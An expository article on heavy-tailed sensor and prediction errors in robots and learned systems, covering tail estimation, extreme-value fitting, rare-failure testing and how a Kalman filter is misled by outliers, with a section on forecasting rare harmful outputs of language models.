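# Heavy-tailed uncertainty in learned decision-making and the cost of conservative Gaussian approximations

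## Heavy-tailed errors and the Gaussian assumption

A machine that acts on measurements has to allow for errors in them. Designers usually assume these errors follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve around zero, so they expect large errors to be rare enough to ignore. Many real errors are heavy-tailed instead, meaning that very large values are uncommon but occur far more often than they would under a bell curve of the same width. An engineer can ignore the difference and accept an occasional serious failure, or always guard against the worst errors and give up much of what the machine could do. Research on heavy-tailed uncertainty looks for ways to avoid both outcomes.

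A delivery robot carries parcels along city pavements. Its software uses measurements from sensors (a satellite receiver, a camera, and encoders that count wheel turns) to compute a state estimate, which is a best guess of where the robot and the people around it are. An environment model predicts what will happen next, such as where a cyclist will be in two seconds. A policy, the rule that turns estimates into actions, then picks a speed and a direction. The robot earns reward for completed deliveries and loses it for delays and collisions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of loop as see, think, act. The robot is a learned decision-maker if training data, rather than a programmer, shaped some of these parts.

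Gammelli and colleagues define a sensor's error as the measured value minus the true one. Some errors are systematic, and calibration can in principle remove them. The rest are random and have to be described with a probability distribution. On a moving robot, the two kinds are harder to tell apart because the surroundings keep changing.

### Light and heavy tails

A distribution gives the probability that an error falls in a given range. Its variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is the usual unit for the size of an error. The 99% quantile is the value that 99% of errors fall below. For a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the density at $x$ is proportional to $\exp(-x^2/2\sigma^2)$. Because $x$ is squared in the exponent, large errors quickly become rare as their size increases, and an error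 above 8 standard deviations is about 50 billion times less likely than one above 4.

*The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, uses the exponential distribution as the border between light and heavy tails. A tail is heavy if the ratio of $P(X>x)$ to $e^{-\mu x}$ is unbounded for every positive $\mu$, so no exponential curve bounds it, however slowly the curve falls. The most important case is the power law, where $P(X>x)$ is proportional to $x^{-a}$ and $a$ is the tail index. Doubling $x$ then divides the probability by $2^a$, which is only 8 when $a=3$, regardless of the starting point. The variance is infinite when $a \le 2$, and the mean is also infinite when $a \le 1$.

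Engineers use these terms more loosely. *Robust Gaussian Filtering using a Pseudo Measurement* (Wüthrich, Garcia Cifuentes and colleagues, 2015) calls a tail fat if it falls more slowly than a Gaussian's, which includes many distributions that are light-tailed by the strict definition. The looser definition does little harm for errors of the size a robot meets every day, but it can do a lot when someone extrapolates to errors larger than any yet recorded.

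### Three models of an error with outliers

The Student-t distribution resembles a Gaussian near its centre and a power law in its tails. Besides a centre and a scale, it has one parameter, the degrees of freedom, which equals its tail index. At high values of this parameter, the distribution is nearly Gaussian. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Improved GNSS Positioning in Urban Environments Using a Logistic Error Model*, fitted it to errors in satellite range measurements from three sites in Hong Kong, with more than 50,000 readings at each. They obtained 4.7 degrees of freedom on a waterfront promenade, 2.5 beside a high-rise building and 3.2 at the most built-up site. All three fits have heavy tails but finite variance. The fits pool readings from all visible satellites, so part of the heaviness may come from mixing good satellites with bad ones.

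With one degree of freedom the Student-t becomes the Cauchy distribution. If its centre is zero and its scale $\lambda$, the density is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\pi\lambda}\cdot\frac{1}{1+(x/\lambda)^2}.$$

A Cauchy distribution with scale $\lambda$ has neither a mean nor a variance. About one error in eight lies more than $5\lambda$ from the centre. The mean of a thousand independent Cauchy errors has the same distribution as a single error, so averaging readings, the usual way to reduce noise, does not help.

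A contaminated mixture describes a sensor that sometimes fails. In its simulations, *Robust Kalman filter for heavy-tailed process and measurement noises* draws each disturbance from a Gaussian of the nominal width with probability 0.9 and from one six times wider with probability 0.1. About 4% of the disturbances then exceed five nominal standard deviations. Strictly speaking, this mixture is light-tailed, because its tail decays like that of the wider Gaussian. Wüthrich and colleagues used a harsher version that is truly heavy-tailed, in which the 10% comes from a Cauchy distribution with a scale ten times the Gaussian's standard deviation.

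### A Gaussian and a Student-t with the same variance

Suppose the robot's position error follows a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and its designer uses a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. The Student-t has density $2/\pi(1+x^2)^2$, and the chance of an error beyond $x$ in either direction is $1-\frac{2}{\pi}\left(\arctan x + \frac{x}{1+x^2}\right)$.

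| Error larger than | Gaussian | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 32% | 18% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 6 in 10 million | 3 in 1,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 800 trillion | 8 in 10,000 |

The Gaussian is slightly conservative for thresholds up to about 2.1 standard deviations, because it overstates how often errors exceed them. Beyond that it understates the risk, by a factor of more than 5,000 at 5 standard deviations. Counting how many errors stay within 2 standard deviations would not reveal this problem. If the robot takes ten independent readings a second, a designer using the Gaussian will expect an error beyond 5 standard deviations every two days, when one actually occurs every half minute.

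Wüthrich and colleagues argue that an engineer who truly believed in Gaussian errors would have to accept a bet, at odds of about $7 \times 10^{14}$ to 1, that no measurement will land more than 8 standard deviations from the true state. (Direct calculation gives closer to $8 \times 10^{14}$.) Few engineers would take the bet, since nobody can rule out some unforeseen physical effect in the sensor. Wüthrich and colleagues conclude that people choose the Gaussian because it is analytically convenient, not because it describes what they believe.

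### Bias, skew, several peaks and changing variance

Errors can also be non-Gaussian in other ways, which need other remedies. A biased error has a nonzero mean. If a map is shifted half a metre north, the robot's position estimate is biased but has no outliers, and subtracting half a metre corrects it. A skewed error extends further in one direction than in the other. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a sonar whose timing circuits produce noise with a single symmetric peak. Near surfaces that reflect sound coherently, the sonar also tends to overestimate distance, so an accurate error distribution has two peaks and is skewed. Neither peak needs to have a heavy tail, and if the sonar cannot return a reading above ten metres, its error has a hard limit.

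Changing variance is harder to tell apart from a heavy tail. Suppose the camera's position error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 cm by day and 50 cm by night. Software with a clock can use the right standard deviation, but an analyst who pools a week of errors into one histogram will see a sharp peak with long flanks and may well report a heavy tail. If the variance instead varies randomly according to an inverse-gamma distribution, the pooled errors follow a Student-t distribution, which is heavy-tailed. In practice, the distinction depends on whether the robot can observe anything that reveals the current variance.

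Real errors often combine several of these faults. At the most built-up Hong Kong site, the errors had a heavy tail, and the Gaussian that Li and colleagues fitted had a mean 57 m from zero and a standard deviation of 71 m. Widening the Gaussian would cover more of the outliers but would not move its mean.

### Where large errors come from

A satellite receiver calculates distance by multiplying a radio signal's travel time by the speed of light, so 100 nanoseconds of extra delay add 30 m. *GNSS Anomaly Detection in Urban Canyons* (Ahmed, Ballal et al., 2026) separates two ways buildings cause timing errors. In multipath reception, the direct signal arrives together with reflections. The receiver finds the arrival time by sliding a copy of the satellite's code along the incoming signal until the two match best. A reflection distorts that match and shifts the best point earlier or later, depending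 on the reflection's strength, delay and phase. In non-line-of-sight reception, a wall blocks the direct path and the receiver tracks only a reflection. The reflected path is always longer, so the error is positive, and its size depends on the geometry of the street. Standard models correct for satellite clocks and the atmosphere, but there is no universal correction for the effects of the walls around a particular robot. Indoors, obstacles cause similar errors in ultra-wideband radio ranging, where *ARC* (2026) describes heavy tails occurring together with positive bias.

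Radar is subject to an error called glint. A lorry reflects the signal from many surfaces at once, and the apparent centre of the reflections wanders as the lorry turns. In *Bayesian approach to target tracking in the presence of glint*, Gordon and Whitby (1995) describe the resulting errors as heavy-tailed and correlated in time, and expect them to be worst for large targets at short range. The correlation makes tracking harder because several bad readings in a row can agree with one another. In *A Robust Interacting Multi-Model Multi-Bernoulli Mixture Filter for Maneuvering Multitarget Tracking*, Yu, Gu and Su (2024) trace glint to the same cause and replace the Gaussian with a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall exponentially.

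Cameras produce a different kind of outlier. A robot that locates itself by matching camera images against stored ones can confuse two street corners that look alike, a problem called perceptual aliasing. A false match can put the robot anywhere on its map, so the size of the error depends on the size of the map and hardly at all on the camera's quality. *Illumination-Robust Localization around Unknown Space Objects using Multispectral Image Fusion* (2025) warns that one false match can corrupt an entire estimated trajectory, and *riMESA* (2026), on teams of robots that build a shared map, treats such matches as inevitable over a long enough operation. For a test in *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* (2026), researchers found a stretch of images in which none of the nine best matches came from the right place, even though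 a correct stored view existed. They searched for such a stretch deliberately, so the example does not show how often this happens.

Prediction errors also come in bursts. *Unscented KalmanNet* (2026) simulates a target that follows steering commands the tracker cannot observe, while the tracker's model lets the turn rate drift at random. The model's error is proportional to the gap between the commanded and current turn rates, which is small while the target holds its course and large when it swerves. Similarly, the delivery robot's forecast error jumps when a cyclist dodges a pothole, and the error in its model of its own motion jumps when a gust pushes it sideways. A motion model tuned on calm periods will encounter outliers whether or not gusts follow a power law.

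Learned components add errors of their own. *Proprioceptive-only State Estimation for Legged Robots with Set-Coverage Measurements of Learned Dynamics* (2026) studies a neural network that predicts a walking robot's motion. The network's errors looked close to Gaussian on its training data, but when it was trained on a single sequence, its errors on a test trajectory were clearly non-Gaussian. According to the paper, errors on unfamiliar ground can have several peaks, skew or heavy tails. An error model fitted to the training set may therefore be wrong on new data. Rewards can also be heavy-tailed. Tajdini, Scarlett and Jamieson (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, give volatile asset returns, the value of sales from online advertising and packet delays in networks as examples, and observe that most theory of learning from rewards assumes light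 tails.

### Why engineers use Gaussians anyway

The best-known argument for assuming Gaussian errors is the central limit theorem. The standardised sum of many independent contributions approaches a Gaussian, whatever their individual distributions, if each has finite variance and none is large enough to dominate. Electronic noise in a receiver fits these conditions well, but an error from a reflection off an office block does not, because that single cause outweighs all the others. Nair and colleagues point to a generalised version of the theorem, usually missing from introductory courses, in which sums converge either to a Gaussian or to a heavy-tailed distribution. They add that heavy tails are even more likely when variables combine through products or maxima instead of sums.

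Even where the ordinary central limit theorem applies, it describes the centre of the distribution much better than the tail. If we average $n$ independent errors from the Student-t in the table, the chance that the average lies more than 5 of its own standard deviations from zero falls only roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. At $n = 100$, that chance is still a few in 10,000, hundreds of times the Gaussian figure.

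Convenience is a strong reason to assume Gaussian errors. Suppose the robot's position estimate is Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $P$, and a reading $y$ arrives with Gaussian noise of variance $R$. The updated estimate is also Gaussian, with mean $m + K(y-m)$ and variance $(1-K)P$, where $K = P/(P+R)$. This is the Kalman filter in one dimension. It is exact for linear systems with Gaussian noise, and the robot can run it hundreds of times a second while storing only two numbers. For most other combinations of model and noise, the update has no closed form. When the robot handles many measurements at once, Gaussian noise makes finding the most probable state a least-squares problem, which has fast, mature solvers. The drawback is that the mean moves in proportion to $y-m$ without limit, so with $P=R$ a reading 100 m from the current estimate moves it 50 m.

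Gaussian errors are also easy to add. The sum of independent Gaussian errors is Gaussian, and the variances add, so a hundred wheel-measurement steps with a standard deviation of 1 cm each give a total standard deviation of 10 cm. Sums of Student-t errors are generally not Student-t. Cauchy errors are an exception, but their scales add, so a hundred steps give a hundred times the scale of one. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors*, cite the Gaussian's behaviour under addition as a reason navigation systems rely on Gaussian overbounds, which are deliberately too wide. They also note that the core of a heavy-tailed satellite error distribution can look quite Gaussian, with the excess beginning 2 or 3 standard deviations out. In the waterfront data from Hong Kong, ordinary least squares performed competitively during short spells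 when direct signals dominated, so the Gaussian assumption can be reasonable in good conditions.

### One large error or many small ones

Heavy tails change both how often large total errors occur and how they arise. Suppose two independent errors, each with variance 1, add up to 10. If they are Gaussian, the most likely split is 5 and 5, with a probability density about 70 billion ($e^{25}$) times that of 10 and 0. With the Student-t from the table, 10 and 0 is instead about 45 times as likely as 5 and 5. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) studies this contrast and shows that one term can dominate even for some distributions just outside the heavy-tailed class.

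For $n$ independent errors from one of the usual heavy-tailed distributions, and for a large enough total $x$, the rule is

$$P(X_1+\dots+X_n > x) \approx P(\max_i X_i > x) \approx n\,P(X_1 > x).$$

*The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) gives the rule its usual name. A large sum is about as probable as one large term, because one large term is nearly always the cause. Probabilists call this a catastrophe, in contrast to the conspiracy of many small shifts that produces extremes under light tails. The rule assumes independent terms, which is a strong assumption for a robot because its errors carry over from one second to the next. In *Clustering of large deviations in heavy-tailed moving averages*, Wang and Samorodnitsky (2026) prove that a single shock still accounts for the extreme event in one family of processes with long memory, but the shock's effect lingers and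 further extreme events cluster around the first. If the delivery robot turns up 40 m from where its software placed it, the first thing to look for is a single wheel slip or false match that nothing afterwards corrected.

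## Measuring the tail from data

Choosing a safety margin for the delivery robot requires knowing how heavy its error tail is. The steps for measuring the tail follow a fairly fixed order: collect errors against a trusted reference, separate them by operating condition, plot them, estimate the tail index, fit a model to the tail above a threshold, and state how rare an error can be for the data to support an estimate of its probability.

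In Hong Kong, Li and colleagues compared an ordinary receiver's readings with the true position, which they took from a high-precision reference system. The reference has to keep working where the sensor does badly, because if it drops out between tall buildings, the worst errors are never recorded. Grouping readings by condition prevents a change in variance from being mistaken for a heavy tail, but leaves fewer readings in each group. Li and colleagues pooled the satellites at each site because grouping the readings by the satellites' height above the horizon would have left too few for a stable fit.

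### Quantile-quantile plots

To draw a quantile-quantile plot, an engineer sorts the $n$ errors and pairs the $j$-th smallest with the value that a Gaussian of the same mean and variance has at probability $j/(n+1)$. If the errors are Gaussian, the points fall close to a straight line. If a thousand errors come from a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to variance 1, the error at the 90% point is only about 0.95, compared with a Gaussian value of 1.28, but the largest error is around 6, compared with a Gaussian value of 3.1. The plot is therefore flatter than the Gaussian line in the middle and steeper at both ends. A skewed error distribution usually bends the two ends differently.

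A second plot checks for a power law. If the engineer plots the logarithms of the largest errors against the quantiles of an exponential distribution, a power law gives a straight line with slope $1/a$. In both plots the last few points vary a lot by chance, so it helps to simulate many samples from the fitted model and draw the band they cover. In *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, Belzile and Davison (2026) did this for rainfall in Padua. Every observation fell inside the band, but the band was very wide at the top.

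### Why sample kurtosis misleads

Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It equals 3 for every Gaussian, and statistical software often reports it as a measure of tail weight. For a power law, the average fourth power is infinite unless the tail index is above 4, and two of the three Hong Kong fits have a tail index well below 4.

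A finite sample still has a finite kurtosis, but its value depends heavily on the number of readings. Van Zyl (2018) notes in *An Empirical Study of the Behaviour of the Sample Kurtosis* that the kurtosis of $n$ readings can never exceed $n$, and that one extreme reading among ordinary ones is enough to bring it near that limit. In van Zyl's simulations of stable distributions, a heavy-tailed family with tail index $a$ below 2, the excess over 3 grew roughly as $n(1-a/2)$. Doubling the length of a test drive would therefore roughly double the excess, even if the sensor did not change.

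A single value can also dominate the sample kurtosis. *Stylized Facts and Simulating Long Range Financial Data* (2016) reports that removing the largest movement from a long record of the S&P 500 share index lowers the kurtosis from 21.51 to 15.37, so this one day supplied more than a quarter of the sum of fourth powers. According to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), the largest of 10,000 Gaussian values should supply about 0.8% of the sum. Kurtosis is still somewhat useful for ranking samples of similar size. When van Zyl simulated pairs of samples with tail indices of 1.25 and 1.75, comparing their kurtosis identified the heavier tail about 82% of the time.

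### The Hill estimator

If errors follow a power law above some value $u$, then $\ln(X/u)$ has an exponential distribution with mean $\xi = 1/a$. The Hill estimator is simply the average of these logarithms over the $k$ largest errors, with the next largest serving as $u$:

$$\hat\xi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{X_{(i)}}{X_{(k+1)}}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\hat\xi}{\sqrt{k}},$$

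where $X_{(1)}$ is the largest error. Suppose the robot's five largest position errors are 20, 12, 9, 7 and 6 m, and the sixth is 5 m. Dividing by 5 and taking logarithms gives 1.39, 0.88, 0.59, 0.34 and 0.18. Their average is 0.67, so the tail index is about 1.5. The standard error is about 0.3, and a rough 95% interval for $\xi$ runs from 0.08 to 1.26, or from 12 down to 0.8 in the tail index. At one end of that range even the fourth moment is finite, and at the other the mean is infinite. With 500 large errors in place of five, the standard error would be 0.03.

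The estimator is also sensitive to bias. If a map offset adds 3 m to all six errors, $\hat\xi$ falls to 0.49 and the tail index rises to 2.1, so the estimated variance changes from infinite to finite. The engineer should therefore remove any known bias first. The estimate also depends on $k$, which is usually chosen with the help of a Hill plot. The plot shows the estimate for every $k$, and the user looks for a range where it is stable. Belzile and Davison call this notoriously difficult because the curve behaves much like a random walk.

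### Fitting the tail above a threshold

The Hill estimator presupposes a power law. A more general method rests on a theorem from the 1970s: for a very wide class of distributions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold $u$ approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution,

$$P(X-u > x \mid X>u) \approx \left(1+\frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ depends on the threshold, and the shape $\xi$ describes the tail. A positive $\xi$ means a power law with index $1/\xi$. At $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes the exponential $e^{-x/\sigma}$, and a negative $\xi$ puts a hard limit on the error at $u-\sigma/\xi$. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) uses such fits to train policies and describes the peaks-over-threshold procedure. The analyst picks a threshold,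 subtracts it from every observation above it, fits $\xi$ and $\sigma$ to the excesses, and puts the estimates into a formula for the tail quantity of interest.

The threshold is hard to choose because a low one biases the fit by including errors from outside the tail, while a high one leaves few excesses and makes the estimate noisy. The standard error of $\hat\xi$ under maximum likelihood is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of excesses. Estimating a $\xi$ of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1 therefore requires 225 excesses, or 4,500 independent readings if the threshold is at the 95th percentile. Hill's estimator would need only 25 excesses, but only if the errors follow a pure power law above the threshold.

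Once the generalized Pareto form holds, raising the threshold from $u$ to $v$ changes $\sigma$ to $\sigma+\xi(v-u)$ and leaves $\xi$ unchanged, so one check is to refit at a series of thresholds and take the lowest one above which $\hat\xi$ stays steady within its uncertainty. This does not always work. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (Murphy, Tawn and Varty, 2023) gives the example of 154 flood peaks on the River Nidd in England, where low thresholds give $\hat\xi$ near 0.5, a very heavy tail, and high thresholds give about −0.5, a tail with a finite upper limit.

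Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 procedures for selecting a threshold and found none entirely satisfactory. They doubt that a correct threshold exists, since most distributions change gradually from bulk to tail. Formal tests of fit do not determine the right threshold either. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) point out in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* that failing to reject the generalized Pareto distribution does not show that the excesses follow it.

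### Extrapolating beyond the data

If $k$ of $n$ readings exceed $u$, the fitted error with exceedance probability $p$ is

$$x_p = u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{k}{np}\right)^{\xi}-1\right].$$

With Hill's estimator, $\sigma = \xi u$ and the formula simplifies to $u\,(k/np)^{\xi}$. Suppose the robot's six errors were the largest of 100 readings, and the designer wants the error that one reading in 1,000 exceeds. Then $k/np = 50$, and the estimate is $5\times 50^{0.67}$, or about 70 m, although the largest observed error is 20 m. Moving $\hat\xi$ down or up by one standard error changes the estimate to 21 m or about 230 m.

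Davar and colleagues describe another standard estimator, the method of moments, which chooses $\xi$ and $\sigma$ to match the mean and variance of the excesses. For these five excesses it gives different results, with $\xi = -0.16$, a one-in-1,000 error of 25 m, and a maximum possible error of 46 m. By construction, it cannot return a $\xi$ above one half. Five excesses are too few for any of these estimates to be reliable; Belzile and Davison suggest 20 as a bare minimum.

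Tail estimates can vary widely between methods even with a large sample. Belzile and Davison applied the procedures to 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua, covering 139 years, to estimate the daily total that should be exceeded once a century. Generalized Pareto fits gave 108 to 125 mm despite very different thresholds. The other methods, mostly based on Hill's estimator, gave 48 to 348 mm.

Published intervals are also often too narrow, because analysts treat their chosen threshold as known. In simulations with samples of 1,000, Murphy and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals for quantiles at the edge of the data and beyond contained the true value only 79% to 83% of the time. When they resampled the data, chose a new threshold for each resample and refitted, coverage rose to 94% or 95%, and the intervals became 48% to 62% wider on average. For Gaussian data, which approach the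 limiting form very slowly, even these wider intervals contained the true value of the most extreme quantile only 76% of the time.

A simple count gives a first idea of how far into the tail the data reach. About ten of 50,000 independent readings exceed the one-in-5,000 error, which is enough to estimate that frequency to within roughly 30%. Estimates for errors much rarer than one in 50,000 come almost entirely from the fitted curve.

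### What failure-free testing can show

Sometimes the engineer has only a count of trials and failures, with no error sizes to fit. If each of $n$ independent trials fails with probability $p$, the chance of no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives $p \approx 3/n$, since $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ trials without a failure is therefore about $3/n$. Demonstrating a rate below 1 in 10,000 at this confidence level takes about 30,000 deliveries without a failure. If one delivery fails, the total required rises to about 47,000.

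A robot that meets the target can still fail to pass. If its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the target rate, it has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in the 30,000 trials. The bound also holds only for the conditions of the trials, so 30,000 summer deliveries give no bound on the failure rate on ice.

### Importance sampling and stress tests

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials by making failures more common in a simulator and then correcting for the change. Suppose strong gusts occur in one delivery in 1,000 and cause a failure in a tenth of those cases, so the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The engineer simulates 1,000 deliveries, half of them with gusts. Each gusty run counts with weight $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. About 50 runs fail, and the estimate is $50\times 0.002/1000$, which matches the true rate of 1 in 10,000, with a standard error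 of about 14%. Ordinary sampling would need around half a million runs for the same precision.

This reduction in runs depends on knowing what causes failures and how often that cause occurs. If the robot also fails in calm weather once in 10,000 deliveries, the true rate is twice the estimate, yet the 500 calm runs have only a 5% chance of containing such a failure. Davar and colleagues note that in complex, nonlinear systems nobody may know how to change the simulated conditions to make failures more common. Multilevel splitting needs less prior knowledge. It keeps the tenth of runs that come closest to failing, restarts copies from those points, and repeats, so four rounds reach events of probability 1 in 10,000. However, its measure of closeness must track actual progress towards failure, and both methods need a simulator that is accurate under rare conditions.

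Similar methods can estimate the probability of rare outputs from language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, where ordinary sampling is infeasible. It warns that a model's internal activations also have heavy tails, which can remain after the usual step of removing correlations and mostly lead to overestimates.

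A stress test searches directly for conditions that break the system. It helps engineers find faults to repair, but they can't estimate a failure rate from it unless they also know how often those conditions arise. Causing failures on purpose can also be dangerous, as Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) observe in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* about AI systems whose failures could be severe.

### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

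Near misses provide information that a count of failures omits. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes studies that fitted extreme-value models to near misses in ordinary driving. The predicted collision rates agreed with traffic statistics, and the studies needed far less driving than failure-free testing would.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to language models. A developer may test a few thousand queries before release, while users send billions, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that events nobody saw in development will become prominent at that scale. Because a model picks its words partly at random, a query it refuses in testing may get a harmful answer another time. Jones and colleagues therefore measured each query's elicitation probability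 $p$, the chance that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. When that behaviour was a specific answer, they could calculate $p$ from the model's word probabilities without waiting for a failure.

They converted $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, and took the ten highest scores in the test set. They fitted a straight line relating each of these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries above it, then extended the line to forecast the highest score in a much larger deployment. A straight line on this scale means an exponential tail, so the method amounts to a peaks-over-threshold fit with $\xi$ fixed at zero.

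The main experiment tested four Anthropic models from 2024 with queries seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they fitted a Gaussian to all the scores.

| Forecast | Line through top ten scores | Gaussian fit to all scores |
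|---|---|---|
| Highest $p$ in deployment, average error | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Same forecast, share too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of queries with $p$ above a set level, average error | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, average error (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gaussian did worse in every row, and it usually erred in the dangerous direction. The line was still far from exact. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, and since 72% of its forecasts came within a factor of ten, some of the others must have missed by much more than that. When the line was extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of its forecasts came within a factor of ten. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they always drew test and deployment queries from the same source.

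Schwarzer and Niekum separate the error in such forecasts into random noise, which tends to make them too high, and two effects that depend on the model. If the tail of the scores is heavier than exponential, the true curve bends away from the line and the forecast is too low. It is also too low if deployment contains a rare, risky kind of query that the test set lacks. In one experiment, such queries made up 0.32% of the total, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 nearly always contained at least one. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

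*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a more favourable result, in which 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful queries was enough to forecast the worst-case risk in the other 70% reliably. This task was much easier, because the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set. The queries were also 25 paraphrases each of 309 requests, so a random split would put versions of the same request on both sides.

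### How measurement goes wrong

Discarding outliers can remove the tail from a dataset. *Instability and Information* (2015) remarks that elementary statistics courses often advise students to discard them, and that this advice is highly deceptive if the true distribution is heavy-tailed. If someone removes the robot's 20 m error as a glitch, the Hill estimate falls from 0.67 to 0.50, and the estimated one-in-1,000 error falls from 70 m to 31 m. Sensor software may reject implausible readings without logging them, before anyone sees the data. Excluding a reading is justified only if the same fault cannot occur in service, or if the robot will reject such readings there too.

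Dependence between readings makes a dataset look larger than it is. If a reflection corrupts the satellite signal for three seconds at ten readings a second, the log gains 30 large errors from one event. Fifty minutes of driving yields 30,000 readings but far fewer independent trials, so the $3/n$ rule does not apply. The usual remedy is declustering, which keeps only the largest error from each burst. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025), a study of crash risk from dense vehicle-tracking data, avoids the problem by keeping only the most extreme value in each block of data. Belzile and Davison found in simulations that dependence hardly affected the choice of threshold but badly biased the extrapolated levels unless the analyst allowed for it.

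A carefully fitted tail can forecast poorly when conditions change. When Schwarzer and Niekum took test queries only from the mildest family of attacks and deployment queries from the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. The robot would face the same problem if we measured the tail on wide suburban streets and applied it downtown.

Finally, a mixture of conditions, each with Gaussian errors, can look like a power law. For the Hong Kong waterfront, Li and colleagues fitted both a Student-t and a mixture of two Gaussians, one with a standard deviation of 14 m for 93% of readings and one with 48 m for the rest. Both fits looked plausible. The Student-t puts about 1 reading in 1,000 beyond 100 m, and the mixture puts nearly 3 in 1,000 there. Beyond 300 m, the Student-t gives about 1 in 150,000 and the mixture 3 in 100 billion, a ratio of roughly 200,000. Even if the Student-t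 were correct, the 51,837 waterfront readings would probably contain no error that large, so collecting more readings from the same spot would be a slow way to decide between the fits. It may be quicker to look for a physical cause of the wider component, such as a blocked satellite, and check whether the errors are Gaussian both with and without it.

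## How ignoring outliers leads to costly failures

A system that treats heavy-tailed errors as Gaussian can work well for months, because most readings are ordinary. When an outlier arrives, the system may act on a badly wrong estimate while reporting that it is accurate.

### One bad reading in a Kalman filter

Suppose the delivery robot is waiting at a kerb. Its position estimate $m$ is 0, which happens to be correct, and has a variance $P$ of 1, or a standard deviation of 1 m. The software assumes that satellite readings also have a variance $R$ of 1. A signal that has bounced off a building then gives a reading $y$ of 20 m. The Kalman update introduced earlier then gives

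$$K=\frac{P}{P+R}=\frac{1}{2},\qquad m+K(y-m)=0+\frac{20}{2}=10,\qquad (1-K)P=\frac{1}{2}.$$

The estimate is now 10 m wrong, and its reported standard deviation has fallen from 1 m to $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71 m. The error is 14 times the reported standard deviation.

This happens because the reading appears in the formula for the mean but not the variance. A reading of 0.2 m would have produced the same 0.71 m. Wüthrich and colleagues show that all Gaussian filters behave this way, including those engineers use for nonlinear systems. The behaviour is correct for a linear system whose noise really is Gaussian with a known variance, because a surprising reading then gives no new information about the noise. If the noise is heavy-tailed, a reading 20 m away is probably a bad one. For their simulated sensor with occasional Cauchy errors, the exact estimate follows readings up to about 5 units from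 the prediction and is largely unaffected by those farther away.

The size of the correction also follows from the Gaussian assumption. When two Gaussian errors of equal variance add up to a large total, each most likely contributed half, so the filter attributes 10 m of the 20 m gap to the prediction and 10 m to the reading. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (Walsh, 2024) also explains that the filter over-adjusts so that the remaining error fits the Gaussian. Under the model, the gap should have a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{P+R}$, or 1.4 m, so a gap of 20 m is almost impossible. The software has already calculated this gap, but the standard update does not use it to check whether the reading is reliable.

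How long the error lasts depends on the motion model. If the model assumes the robot is stationary, $n$ accurate readings reduce the error to $20/(n+2)$ m and the reported standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{n+2}$ m. It takes 98 accurate readings, or about ten seconds at ten readings a second, before the true position lies within two reported standard deviations of the estimate. If the model instead adds a variance of 0.5 between readings to allow for movement, $K$ stays at one half, the error halves with each accurate reading, and three readings are enough.

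A filter that also tracks speed can spread the error further. If the position and speed errors have a covariance of 0.3, the same bad reading adds $0.3/2\times 20$, or 3 m/s, to the estimated speed. Without further readings, the predicted position would be 16 m wrong two seconds later. Outliers abruptly pull the estimated track off course in Walsh's simulation of an object moving at constant velocity, and the effects persist.

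A run of bad readings can be worse, even if the software checks each one. Suppose the reflected path lengthens gradually and the error grows by 1 m per reading. With $K = 1/2$, each reading soon differs from the prediction by only 2 m, or 1.4 standard deviations, which would pass most plausibility checks. After 20 readings the estimate is about 19 m wrong. When the direct signal returns, the accurate reading looks like an outlier, and a filter that discards outliers may reject it.

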